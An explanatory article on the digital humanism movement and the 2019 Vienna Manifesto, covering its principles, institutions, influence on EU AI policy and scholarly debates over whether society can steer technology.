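# Digital humanism and the Vienna Manifesto of 2019

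## How the Vienna Manifesto came about and what it demands

Digital humanism is the view that people should study digital technology and shape it to serve human values, human rights and democracy. It is also the name of a movement in which computer scientists work with philosophers, lawyers and social scientists on AI, social media, surveillance and the power of large technology companies. The movement took its present form in 2019 with the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* from TU Wien, Vienna's university of technology. The two-page manifesto contains eleven principles. Hannes Werthner, then dean of TU Wien's Faculty of Informatics, led the 32 authors.

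Digital humanism is different from the digital humanities. In *Digital Humanism*, a 2024 interview with the media theorist Gunther Reisinger, Werthner defined the digital humanities as the use of mathematical and computing methods in the humanities. A historian who runs statistics over ten thousand digitised letters is working in this field. Werthner called digital humanism "reflective computer science", in which computer scientists look at what their work does to society and bring in other disciplines to help. They might ask, for example, whether a hiring program should exist.

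Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Its adherents look to brain implants and artificial limbs, and some hope to outlive their bodies. *Digital Humanism* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, 2022) distinguishes humanists, who welcome tools that help people act responsibly within the human condition, from transhumanists, who treat that condition as open to change. Both can welcome a device that lets a paralysed person walk, but they disagree about the wish to abolish death.

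Critical posthumanism faults humanism for setting humans apart from nature and machines and for taking the European man as the model human. It is not about AI replacing people. In *Principles of digital humanism*, Prem (2024), a philosopher in Vienna and a participant in the movement, counts digital humanism as a form of critical posthumanism because digital humanists criticise computing for its fixation on the individual user and have taken up colonialism, the position of women online and the environment. The label only partly fits, because Prem also lists a fundamental difference between people and machines among the principles digital humanists share, and critical posthumanists want to loosen that boundary.

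### Earlier uses of the term

The phrase "digital humanism" is older than the Vienna group and at first meant something different. In *Pour un humanisme numérique* (2011), the historian of religions Milad Doueihi used it to describe the fact that digital technology had become a culture, one that changes how people see objects, relationships and values. Vitali Rosati's review, *Une philosophie du numérique* (2011), stressed that Doueihi was not proposing to govern new technologies by humanist values. Doueihi was adding a fourth humanism to three that the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had distinguished: the aristocratic humanism of the Renaissance, with its rediscovered ancient texts; a bourgeois humanism that came with the European discovery of the East; and the democratic humanism of twentieth-century anthropology, which took in all human societies. Vitali Rosati also pointed out that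 if digital culture supplies the categories in which people think, a critic has no outside position from which to redirect it. The Vienna Manifesto depends on such a position and assumes that it exists.

In 2015 the consulting firm Gartner used "digital humanists" for people who design automation around its users instead of treating them as sources of error. That usage hardly caught on, according to *Akteure, Instrumente und Themen für eine Digital Humanism Initiative in Wien* (Strassnig, Mayer and colleagues, 2019). The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a former German state minister for culture, and the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld came much closer to the later manifesto in their book, published in German in 2018 and in English in 2022. They set digital humanism against what they call "Silicon Valley ideology", the hope that engineers can build a transparent, error-free world and eventually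 leave flawed humans behind. Unlike Doueihi's humanism, theirs includes an ethical demand. Werthner told Reisinger that the book was one origin of the Vienna initiative.

### From a city study to a workshop

The manifesto also had origins in city government. In 2018 the City of Vienna commissioned a study, which *The Digital Humanism Initiative in Vienna* (2020) summarises, to look for an alternative to technocratic plans for digitalisation. Strassnig and colleagues, most of them at the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), interviewed more than 20 people for it, including Werthner. They openly stated that Vienna wanted to become the digital capital of Europe, that there was little demand for another outlying Silicon Valley, and that digital humanism offered a story no other city had yet claimed. They also observed that the term was still loose enough for an initiative to give it new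 meaning. They had found no critical theoretical discussion of it, although Foucault, Derrida and others had long attacked humanism for its universalism.

In the autumn of 2018 the fund took the idea to the international advisory board of Werthner's faculty, which proposed a workshop. One board member, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi of Rice University, had criticised the social effects of computing for years. The workshop took place at TU Wien on 4 and 5 April 2019. More than 100 people came from universities, government, industry and civil society, according to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*, and 12 invited speakers talked about subjects from mobile telephony in Africa to platform economics and the regulation of AI. Vitt (2019), in *Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*, quotes James Larus, a dean at the Swiss university EPFL, who signed the manifesto although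 he thought that pleas for ethics "might have little weight in the commercial race".

Vardi and Werthner led the closing discussion of a declaration, and the participants finished the text online over the following weeks. Hans Akkermans, from Amsterdam, suggested making it a manifesto. Werthner called the result an outcry, aimed partly at computer scientists, and admitted to Reisinger that "we are mostly preaching to the choir". The manifesto's 32 authors include all 12 speakers, as well as Michael Strassnig and Michael Stampfer, who co-wrote the city's study. All 32 worked in Europe or the United States, which is a narrow base for a text about human values in general.

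### The argument of the preamble

At the start of the preamble, Werthner and his co-authors quote Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, who had said that "the system is failing". They then list the problems they see, without citing any studies: monopolies dominate the Web, social media stir up extremism, people drift into echo chambers where they hear only opinions like their own, and privacy gives way to surveillance.

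The Vienna Manifesto next describes co-evolution, the idea that people and technology change each other and neither simply determines the other. According to the manifesto, the same disruption both creates and threatens jobs, and both improves and damages the environment. Machines already surpass people at many tasks in speed, precision and even analytic deduction. The manifesto argues that it is therefore time to combine humanist ideals with critical thought about technical progress. It places itself in the tradition of humanism and the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that urged people to reason for themselves.

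The Vienna Manifesto rests mainly on the claim that digital technologies "do not emerge from nowhere". People choose what a program should do and whose interests it should serve, and they build in assumptions about the world. Many of these choices are then hidden in the code. For example, somebody decided to rank the posts in a news feed by expected clicks, and could have chosen another measure. If this is right, a complaint about technology is a complaint about decisions, and other decisions are possible. But the argument doesn't address who can make them. A choice that one engineer made freely at the start may be impossible for any engineer to change once competitors, advertisers and a billion users have adapted to it.

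The Vienna Manifesto cites the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the city between the world wars, as a model of critical reasoning and of work across disciplines. Strassnig and colleagues give the Circle as one reason the world would find Vienna credible on digital humanism, so the reference helped the city as well as the manifesto's argument.

The manifesto then demands that people "shape technologies in accordance with human values and needs", instead of letting technologies shape people. This demand appears in the preamble, not among the eleven principles. The text never defines "human values", and the closest it comes to a standard is a reference to universal human rights. Prem finds the humanist ideals "not fully detailed" and offers several readings, among them the human being as the measure of all things, kindness (the Latin *humanitas*) and human rights.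 These readings can lead to different products. For example, a chatbot that keeps a lonely person company for hours might count as kind without respecting that person's autonomy.

### The eleven principles

The manifesto gives governments the most concrete tasks. Under the third principle, they must pass effective laws, after broad public debate, to ensure the "prediction accuracy", fairness, equality, accountability and transparency of software. A legislature might comply by requiring every lender that scores applicants by computer to publish its error rate, explain refusals and name a person responsible for them. Fairness is harder to define. If 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in another, a perfectly accurate program approves 80 and 50. That is fair if fairness means equal error rates. But if it means equal approval rates, say 65 in each group, the lender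 must turn down 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who will not. The principle requires both accuracy and fairness but gives no rule for choosing between them.

The fourth principle is that regulators must intervene against technology monopolies and restore competition. Such intervention could include blocking a merger, forcing a sale, or requiring a network to let users take their contacts to a rival. The manifesto does not define "monopoly". Prem reports that digital humanists debate whether the word fits companies such as Amazon and Apple, which set the rules of marketplaces they own.

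The fifth principle covers decisions that could affect human rights, whether made inside or outside government. Humans must continue to make these decisions and answer for them, and automated systems may only support them in doing so. This is stricter than human oversight, which requires only that a person can check, correct or overrule what an automated system decides. A welfare office that lets software refuse claims and hears appeals afterwards has human oversight but still breaks the principle. To comply, an official would have to decide each claim, with the software's output as advice. The words "affect" and "support" are open to interpretation. Because free expression is a human right, a strict reading of "affect" would forbid a platform to delete any post automatically, even though staff could not handle the volume. On a loose reading of "support", a clerk could approve whatever the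 software recommends and still comply.

The first, second and ninth principles apply most directly to practitioners, meaning the engineers, designers and companies that build digital systems. Under these principles, practitioners should design technology to promote democracy and inclusion, put privacy and free speech at the centre of their work, recognise that no technology is neutral, and accept shared responsibility for its effects. A team following them would collect as little personal data as its service needs, test the service with people it might exclude, and write down foreseeable harms before release. The manifesto does not define "inclusion" or give guidance for cases where privacy and free speech conflict, as when someone publishes another person's messages.

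The second principle has also changed. In 2019 it said that social media and online platforms "need to be altered" to protect expression, information and privacy. The English version now on TU Wien's website, which has over 1,000 signatories, omits that sentence, so the principle names two values but doesn't require anyone to change anything. The German text reprinted in Werthner (2026), *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus*, still includes the sentence.

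Four principles concern universities and researchers. The sixth requires computer scientists to work with the social sciences and humanities. The seventh requires universities to be aware of their special responsibility as places of new knowledge and critical thought. The eighth requires academic and industrial researchers to engage openly with wider society and reflect on their methods, while defending the freedom of science. The tenth requires new curricula to combine the humanities, the social sciences and engineering. Some of these demands could be met in straightforward ways, such as adding a compulsory course on the social effects of software to an engineering degree, or including a sociologist in a research project from the start. The Vienna fund called for joint work of that kind in its first major funding round in 2020, according to WWTF's *Digital Humanism*. But the seventh principle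 requires only awareness of a "special responsibility" that is never defined, so no outsider could tell whether a university had failed to meet it.

The manifesto's last principle is that education in computer science and its effects on society must start "as early as possible", though it gives no age. One person whom Strassnig and colleagues interviewed in Vienna remarked that children teach themselves to use digital devices. The interviews suggest that explaining the technical, economic and social workings behind the screen is harder, and that many teachers lack the training for it. A class would meet the principle by building a small recommendation program and then discussing who profits from recommendations, but not by simply receiving tablets.

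### Co-evolution, control and a missing subject

The Vienna Manifesto affirms co-evolution in one paragraph and, three paragraphs later, calls on people to shape technology "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans". Taken literally, these statements conflict, because if people and technology change each other, technology will go on shaping people whatever they decide. The German text by Werthner and his co-authors avoids the contradiction by including the word "nur" ("merely"), so that the demand is to shape technology instead of merely allowing it to shape people. Prem similarly argues that incomplete control is still some control, which leaves open how much control people have and which people have it. *Key statements and conclusions from DigHum2025* (2025) keeps both ideas. It firmly rejects technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society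 can only adapt, and it calls for the co-evolution of digital technologies and social institutions, whereas the 2019 manifesto had described co-evolution as already happening.

The manifesto does not mention superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or human extinction. The term "AI" appears only once, in the principle on curricula. The subject was already known. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld mention warnings by Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that machines could turn against humanity, and they distinguish digital humanism from the views of "the apocalyptics". Werthner and his co-authors neither endorse nor reject such warnings. Readers who fear a loss of control can therefore cite the demand that people shape technology, while those who think this fear is a distraction can cite the opening list of problems, which includes monopolies and surveillance.

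The manifesto's website now offers a plain-language version, CAIML's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*, which the EU project EUDHIT wrote for general readers. The simpler wording changes the content. Privacy and free speech become "non-negotiable", and platforms must also support high-quality information over manipulation and harassment, a new demand that is in tension with free expression. The original calls for regulators to "intervene" with monopolies, while the new heading uses "break up". The rule on decisions is weaker. It applies to decisions that can "seriously affect" rights, such as those in policing, welfare, hiring and healthcare, and people must not leave these "entirely" to machines. The new version drops the Enlightenment, the Vienna Circle and co-evolution, and the call to shape technology instead of being shaped by it is now unqualified. Superintelligence and extinction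 are still absent, though "AI" has moved into the heading of the third principle.

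## Books, conferences and political influence since 2019

The Vienna Manifesto left most of its terms undefined. Its authors and their allies have since turned to writing, teaching and lobbying, much of it through the Digital Humanism Initiative, the network around TU Wien that grew out of the manifesto. The movement's influence is harder to measure than its output, because it has often asked for things that governments were already doing.

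### The books

*Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022) collects 46 short articles, according to TU Wien Informatics. Contributors from computer science, law and the humanities give their own views of how people and machines affect each other. The textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2024) has seven editors, including Werthner, Ghezzi, Nida-Rümelin and Prem. It covers AI, the power of platforms, surveillance, democracy and the ethics of technology, according to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *News, Events, and Highlights*. Werthner's own book, *Digital Humanism: On Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence*, relates digital humanism to recent developments in AI and the Web. It came out in German in January 2025 and in English that June.

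In March 2026, the Bavarian research institute bidt announced in *History, impact, and future of the Digital Humanism movement* that the textbook had passed one million downloads and that *Perspectives* had 824,000. The two books together had passed one million in October 2024, so they added roughly 800,000 in 17 months. Both are free, which helps. But nobody knows how many of these downloads led to reading. If the publisher counts chapters separately, a student who downloads all 46 articles counts 46 times. Downloads by programs that collect texts from the Web may be included too. The totals also don't show how many of the downloads were by students and how many by officials drafting laws.

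### Lectures, summer schools and conferences

The Initiative's lecture series began in June 2020, when Moshe Vardi spoke about the lessons of Covid-19. Later speakers included the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Irina Orssich of the European Commission, who presented the EU's plans for AI regulation in June 2021. The organisers have also invited critics, including Luke Munn, who discussed "The Uselessness of AI Ethics" with Prem in December 2022.

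The summer schools started in Vienna in 2022, and the fifth was held in July 2026. Others took place in Kigali in 2025 and, according to the Digital Humanism Initiative, in Accra in 2026. None of the manifesto's 32 authors came from Africa, and teaching its principles there does not by itself let people there rewrite them. TU Wien reports that in Vienna the manifesto's demand for early education has led to a school elective called "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Humanism" and to courses for adults.

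A conference from 26 to 28 May 2025 produced the key statements against technological determinism. A smaller research meeting followed in November, with published proceedings. The next large conference, "Orientation in turbulent times", ran from 24 to 26 June 2026 at the Austrian Academy of Sciences. According to Austria's science fund, FWF (2026), the organisers wanted to debate what security, democracy and solidarity now mean. News.at's *Orientierung in turbulenter Zeit* (2026) gives about 400 registrations and 120 speakers. That is nearly one speaker for every three registrations, so Werthner's worry about addressing people who already agree still seems fair.

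The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, a keynote speaker, had run Twitter's machine learning ethics team until Elon Musk took over the company in late 2022. She concluded from this that technology companies cannot regulate themselves, according to the organisers' press release, APA-OTS's *Digitaler Humanismus gibt Orientierung für Europas digitale Zukunft* (2026). She also argued that Europe should go beyond regulation and build its own human-centred alternative.

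### The Center for Digital Humanism Vienna

The most tangible result of the 2026 conference was the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna, which the City of Vienna and four local universities (TU Wien, the Central European University, the University of Vienna and the business university WU Wien) presented on the conference's first day. Peter Knees, a professor of computer science at TU Wien who has held a UNESCO Chair on Digital Humanism since 2023, is the center's director-designate.

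News.at reports that the founders have a ten-year plan for the center, with a staff of 15 to 20. The city, two federal ministries and the universities pay for the start. Grants and contracts should then bring in about €1 million a year for research, and later €2.5 to 3 million. Researchers will stay at their own universities, while the center sets up joint projects, advises politicians and officials, and runs conferences and fellowships. This budget is enough for studies and advice but too small to pay for the European alternative that Chowdhury had in mind.

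The city is open about its own interest. Its press release, APA-OTS's *Neues Center for Digital Humanism Vienna stärkt Wien als internationale Hauptstadt* (2026), presents Vienna as the international capital of digital humanism, the role Strassnig and colleagues recommended in their study for the city. The center will also advise some of the governments that fund it. This is common for university institutes, but the center may find it awkward to criticise the city's own software.

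### Public money for research

The Vienna Science and Technology Fund set aside at least €2 million for its first call in 2020, with €200,000 to €400,000 for each project, according to the call document. It received 99 proposals and admitted 26 to the second round. *Proposers' Day* (Strassnig and Lasinger, 2020) lists the main reasons for rejection besides quality. Some teams had not combined computer science with the social sciences or humanities, some used computing only as a tool, and some had proposed projects in the digital humanities rather than digital humanism.

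In its second call, in 2023, the fund gave €3.5 million to six projects chosen from 60 short proposals, according to WWTF's *Informations- und Kommunikationstechnologie 2023*. The average grant was about €580,000. Between the first and second calls, the fund and the Vienna Business Agency paid research organisations and companies to work digital humanism into their strategies.

One example of such support is the Vienna Doctoral College on Digital Humanism, which three of the universities set up in 2024 with the fund and the city. Its doctoral students work across computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. Its calls in January and July 2025 were each for five students. The programme is small, but it follows the manifesto's sixth principle.

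### EUDHIT and the problem of measurement

The European Digital Humanism Initiative (EUDHIT) is an EU-funded project separate from the Initiative at TU Wien. Prem coordinates it from Vienna, and it runs from May 2025 to October 2027, according to KInIT, a participating Slovak research institute. The EU funded only this project out of 23 proposals submitted to its "Digital Humanism" call, DevelopmentAid reports. The grant is a "coordination and support action", which funds networks, guidance and tools more than new research. Besides the plain-language manifesto, the partners have produced a report on generative AI and critical thinking, and they hold symposia where companies present success stories.

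EUDHIT's most ambitious promise is to measure progress. The EU's project description on CORDIS, *Promoting digital humanism principles for an inclusive society*, mentions "metrics and indicators". In his July 2026 talk, *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, Prem lists "indicators for states and organisations" among the key outputs but does not define any. An earlier exercise gives an idea of how they might work. In *Digital Humanism Indicators*, Werthner and Timmers (2023) asked summer-school students to imagine a worldwide observatory and derive national indicators from each of the manifesto's principles.

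Scoring countries is difficult. If the observatory measured privacy by counting fines for misuse of personal data, a high count could come from careless companies or from a strict regulator, so it wouldn't show whether privacy was well protected. An overall score would also need weights, so somebody would have to decide how much free speech makes up for a loss of privacy.

### The Poysdorf Declaration

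On 30 June 2021 the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed the Poysdorf Declaration on Digital Humanism, which did not require their governments to change any laws. As Vitt reported for TU Wien, the ministers condemned the use of digital technologies for disinformation and called for human-centred technology that respects human rights.

The three countries followed up in January 2022, when they and Slovenia circulated an informal paper on human rights and new technologies. In March the three held a workshop in Brussels with the Vienna fund. The programme, Plattform Industrie 4.0's *Digital Humanism and Artificial Intelligence*, lists Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, and Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. The three governments then reported to the other member states in a Council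 of the EU note, *High-level workshop on "Digital Humanism and Artificial Intelligence"* (2022), that all participants agreed on the importance of digital humanism in EU policy. They also called for a "co-evolution of technology, innovation and society", which is close to the manifesto's language.

The declaration cannot have been the origin of the AI Act, because the Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, two months before the ministers met in Poysdorf. The evidence of influence is stronger for research funding. One of the two panels in Brussels was about a roadmap for European research, and Prem notes that the EU's work programme for 2023–24 then called for a project on digital humanism. This sequence doesn't prove a link, but an EU funding call that uses the movement's name is hard to explain without the movement's influence. Digital humanism gained a grant and a place in official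 vocabulary, but neither binds technology companies.

### The AI Act and American pressure

In late 2023 the AI Act was in its final negotiations, and some member states wanted to weaken the rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Public Statement on the EU AI Act* called for signatures against this and warned that the alternative was self-regulation by a few large companies, which had already failed with social media. The final law, published in July 2024, contains a chapter on general-purpose models, as the movement wanted. But the European Parliament, which had a vote on the law, had already taken the same side, so the outcome is not evidence that the statement had any influence.

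In February 2025, the Digital Humanism Initiative asked the EU, in *An Open Letter on the Urgent Need to Regulate Digital Technologies*, to move "forcefully" towards full implementation of the AI Act in 2026. It also asked for full enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which covers how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks, and of the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat competitors and customers. Prem presented the letter as a petition to a committee of the European Parliament on 16 July 2025. All parties there supported it, according to the Initiative's *Written response to our petition by the European Commission*, and the committee kept the petition open.

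The US administration then renewed its threats against these laws. In its statement of 1 September 2025, *In Defense of Dignity and Independence*, the Initiative rejected the American charge that the laws restrict free speech, and argued that the US was really objecting to the limits they put on its digital giants. The Initiative asked readers to support those who defend the European approach, and described the open petition as a way to object if the EU backed down. More than 40 organisations and individuals made a similar appeal the next day (AlgorithmWatch, *Over 40 NGOs call for a firm stance against US threats*, 2025).

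The Commission replied to the petition on 8 September. In the reply, printed in the European Parliament's *Petition No 0710/2025* (2025), it called its commitment to the goals of the AI Act "unchanged" and said that enforcement was independent of trade talks, but it did not promise to keep the 2026 deadline. On 19 November, it proposed postponing that deadline in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, a joint statement by 127 organisations, had opposed the plans in advance. The member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

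The table shows where the law stood in December 2026, based on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act*.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
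| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None (new rule) | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The EU kept the chapter that the Initiative had defended in 2023 and added a ban. But it postponed by 16 months the rules closest to the manifesto's concern with decisions about people's rights, such as who gets a job or a loan.

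American pressure may not be the main reason, although the Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Late technical standards also explain the timeline. Companies were supposed to prove compliance by following these standards, but the standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act places too many demands on companies, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". She also says the talk of "burden reduction" echoes Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. In its open letter, the Initiative had asked the EU to adopt that report for its proposals on integration and investment.

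The record on platforms is better. The Commission closed two cases under the Digital Markets Act with fines, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes 2025 report on the Digital Markets Act implementation* (2026). It fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, two months after the open letter, but had already opened both cases in March 2024. In April 2026 it confirmed plans for a "dialogue" with the US government on digital rules. Civil society groups demanded a halt to the dialogue in EDRi's *No Privileged US Access To Europe's Tech Law Oversight* (2026), fearing it could compromise the independence of enforcement.

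The member states approved the delay that the petition was meant to prevent. One week later, on 6 July 2026, George Metakides, a regular speaker for the Initiative, nevertheless presented the petition as a success in a lecture in Vienna, *Digital Humanism an introduction*. He said that the Commission had "responded positively" and that the prospects for all three laws were good.

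## Whether society can steer technology, and by whose values

The movement's petitions and letters about the AI Act make sense only if laws can change how a technology develops. Digital humanists disagree about how much laws can do this, and about whether giving a human the final say protects people from a machine. Critics, including some sympathetic to the movement, ask whose values would be served by steering technology.

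### Choice or evolution

Prem makes the fullest case for steering technology. He sums up the movement in five principles. The first four form one argument, and the fifth separates people from machines. Digital technologies change people, often for the worse, as when social media damage teenagers' self-image. These technologies must therefore protect people and the environment. Prem counts privacy as part of human dignity, so people cannot sign it away in a contract. Digital technologies should also strengthen democracy and society, for example by giving everyone access to education and by supporting meaningful work. The fourth principle is that people can shape how they use and apply these technologies; if they couldn't, the demands for protection and democracy would be pointless.

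The opposing story is that companies must take each next step to stay competitive and give people what they want. Prem calls this "inevitabilism", a term from Shoshana Zuboff. Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, argues that such talk distracts the public from the intentions of the companies behind a technology. A firm that calls face recognition in shops inevitable does not have to defend its decision to sell the technology. Prem also cites Adrian Daub, who describes how talk of disruption makes slowness look dangerous. A government that asks for time to think then seems backward. These arguments show who gains from the story, but it could still be true.

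Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the manifesto, thinks that people overestimate their control over technology. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee (2022) calls the belief that technology results from deliberate design "digital creationism". He held this belief himself for most of his 40 years of writing software, but now compares it to carrying groceries home and taking credit for the farms, the roads and the shop. Programmers work with languages, libraries and search engines that others built, and Lee thinks these tools shape the result more than all the programmers' decisions do. Users and their culture then largely determine which programs succeed.

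Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain. Boatbuilders in Brittany copied existing boats, and a bad boat sank before anyone could copy it, so in effect the sea designed the boats. Lee similarly calls engineers "agents of mutation" and says teenagers may have done more than engineers to shape Facebook. "We never had control," he concludes, "and we can't lose what we don't have." But he thinks people can still change technology's course with gentle nudges.

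On this view, laws aimed only at companies and engineers will often fail. Lee's example is privacy law, which he thinks has produced small print and pop-up windows while users keep giving up their privacy. He wants incentives and penalties that also affect how people use technology, and he suggests public education and stronger laws on libel and hate speech. He doubts that outlawing specific technologies would achieve much. He also warns that breaking up monopolies could make things worse by speeding up the mutations, a warning that is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's principle on monopolies.

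Buongiorno and Chiaramonte (2024), in *Do we really need a “Digital Humanism”?*, call Lee's position deregulatory and place it within neoliberalism, the doctrine that the state should organise society around markets. They object that if users share responsibility for bad technology, engineers and companies carry less of it. The label "deregulatory" goes too far, because Lee asks for penalties and new laws. He doubts that ethical engineers would be enough to prevent bad outcomes, but he does not argue against teaching engineers ethics. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte do have a point about the effect of Lee's position, since a parliament that followed him would put aside bans and break-ups, two of its strongest tools against large companies.

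Prem replies that people can have some control without having full control. Nature evolves without their full control, yet they farm the land and breed animals. The comparison supports his case more than he notices. A dairy farmer cannot design a cow, but she decides which cows have calves. Lawmakers can sometimes change the conditions that select technologies in a similar way. Suppose a law forbids advertising based on personal data. Apps that depend on such data would stop making money, and engineers would copy other apps instead, without any official designing an app. This would be evolution in Lee's sense, but the law would have done much more than nudge it. Lee's complaint about privacy laws fits the same reading, because pop-ups left data collection profitable and so the old designs survived.

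The comparison is limited because no government owns the Web the way a breeder owns a herd, and a company can keep developing in one country what another has banned. A breeder also knows that she wants more milk, while Prem concedes that society must first agree on where it wants to go. How much control people have probably depends on the size of the market a law covers and on how much users want what it bans. Neither Prem, who offers an analogy, nor Lee, who offers mostly anecdotes, measures this. Their exchange refutes the claim that nobody can steer technology, but it doesn't show that the manifesto's programme would work.

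### A person with the last word

The manifesto states that only people should make decisions that affect human rights. The computer scientist Enrico Nardelli, whom Buongiorno and Chiaramonte quote, wants machines to remain "powerful personal assistants" for repetitive intellectual work and people to make the final decisions, above all those that affect others. The best reason for this is that people can be held responsible in ways a program cannot. A claimant can demand reasons from an official and complain to her superior, and an official who decides carelessly can lose her job.

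Lee objects that a human in the loop "does not necessarily help", because AI systems are already very effective at influencing what people decide. In one of his examples, the phone game Pokémon GO, businesses pay the developer, Niantic, to place a creature nearby, and players walk to the shop of their own free will. Lee asks how a person whom a machine effectively controls could make an autonomous weapon any less evil. *Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2022), his slides for the movement's own summer school, lists keeping humans in the loop among "meagre mitigations".

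Experiments largely support him. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. These misled even very experienced radiologists, who rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

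Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Where people alone had been better than the AI, the combination did better than either. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so there are probably fewer tasks now where people are better.

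Suppose a program recommends granting or refusing each of 1,000 welfare claims and gets 100 of them wrong. An official sees each recommendation and makes the final decision. She corrects 40 of the program's errors but also overrules 50 of its 900 good recommendations. The office now makes 110 mistakes, ten more than the program would have made alone. If she overrules only 10 good recommendations, the total falls to 70. Her review makes decisions more accurate only if she can tell bad recommendations from good ones well enough to correct more errors than she adds.

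An official's office has a lot of influence over whether she can judge a program's recommendations for herself. If she must justify every disagreement in writing but can agree with one click, she will tend to agree. If she records her own view before the recommendation appears, she is more likely to notice a bad one, but then the program saves her little time. The EU's AI Act addresses part of the problem by requiring that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on them, but that awareness won't help her if she has only three minutes for each file.

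A claimant might still prefer the official, who makes 110 mistakes, to the program, which makes 100, because the official can explain a refusal and answer for it. That is a good argument for the manifesto's principle, but it concerns accountability, so the principle's defenders should not also promise accuracy.

Buongiorno and Chiaramonte suggest a better way to locate accountability, drawing on the sociologist Bruno Latour. He argued that neither the gun nor the person kills on their own, since each is different once the gun is in the person's hand, and he located purposeful action in institutions. In the benefits office, the decision comes from the official, the program, and the manager who bought the program and set the three-minute target. A law built on this idea would hold the manager responsible too. People would still answer for decisions, as the manifesto demands, but nobody would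 have to pretend that the official was in control.

### The human in digital humanism

Some governments already steer AI by values. Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026), in *Information Access of the Oppressed*, give two examples. In July 2025 President Trump prohibited federal agencies from buying AI models that incorporate concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A Chinese standards committee requires generative AI not to violate the country's "core socialist values", and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses to answer some questions about Tiananmen Square. These cases count against Lee, at least where a state controls what a chatbot may tell people. They also pose a problem for the manifesto, because both governments could say they were shaping technology by human values. Mitra and colleagues quote the manifesto's demand and ask which values all such projects serve, and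 who decides what counts as a better future.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls himself a "critical friend" of digital humanism, and in *A conceptual analysis and an argument* (2024) he argues for a more critical, posthumanist and political version of it. He starts from the word "human", pointing out that members of the movement define people by their difference from machines. He calls this "negative anthropology" and traces it back at least to Descartes.

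One problem with such a definition is that it changes whenever machines do. Prem lists rationality, language and creativity among the features philosophers have used to set humans apart. Software now writes fluent text and solves hard problems, so a dignity based on these features would shrink with every new model. Adorni (2025) makes a related criticism in *Cyber Humanism in Education*, arguing that digital humanists treat people as subjects to protect and technologies as objects to regulate, and so tend to overlook how AI changes teaching and learning themselves. That division does not easily fit a student who drafts an essay with a chatbot.

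Digital humanists can answer that a negative definition is enough for many purposes. A patient who objects that a hospital treats her as a data point can make her complaint understood without a theory of human nature. Digital humanists can also start from kindness, one of Prem's readings of the humanist ideal. If digital humanism is mainly about caring for people, it doesn't need a list of features that only people have.

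Coeckelbergh accepts that the movement is already political, since it calls for regulation and defends democracy, but he wants it to be more so. The manifesto gives some grounds for this view, because its principles assign tasks to governments, regulators, engineers and universities but give ordinary users and workers little beyond a share in public debate.

Antonio Lucci and Andrea Osti, of the University of Turin, go further in *Exit (digital) humanity* (2024), arguing that every humanism contains a hidden picture of what a human being is and should be. They look for this picture in the manifesto and in the books by Doueihi and by Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld. Doueihi, for example, measures online friendship against Aristotle and Cicero without mentioning that their model friend was a free adult man in a society with slaves. In the 2023 edition of their book, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld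 write that digital technologies change neither the essence of man nor the human condition. Lucci and Osti argue that this treats the citizen of a modern liberal state as the universal human being.

Lucci and Osti trace three values, which they call "Neolithic", to the period when people began to settle down: that having children is good in itself, that human welfare comes before that of other species, and that blood ties are the basis of society. This period began around the twelfth millennium BC, so settled life covers only about 5% of the history of *Homo sapiens*. Skeletons from early settlements are shorter than older ones and have worse teeth. But settled people invented writing, and they described their own way of life as the human one. Lucci and Osti argue that people have no authentic nature that comes before their tools, since people and their tools form each other.

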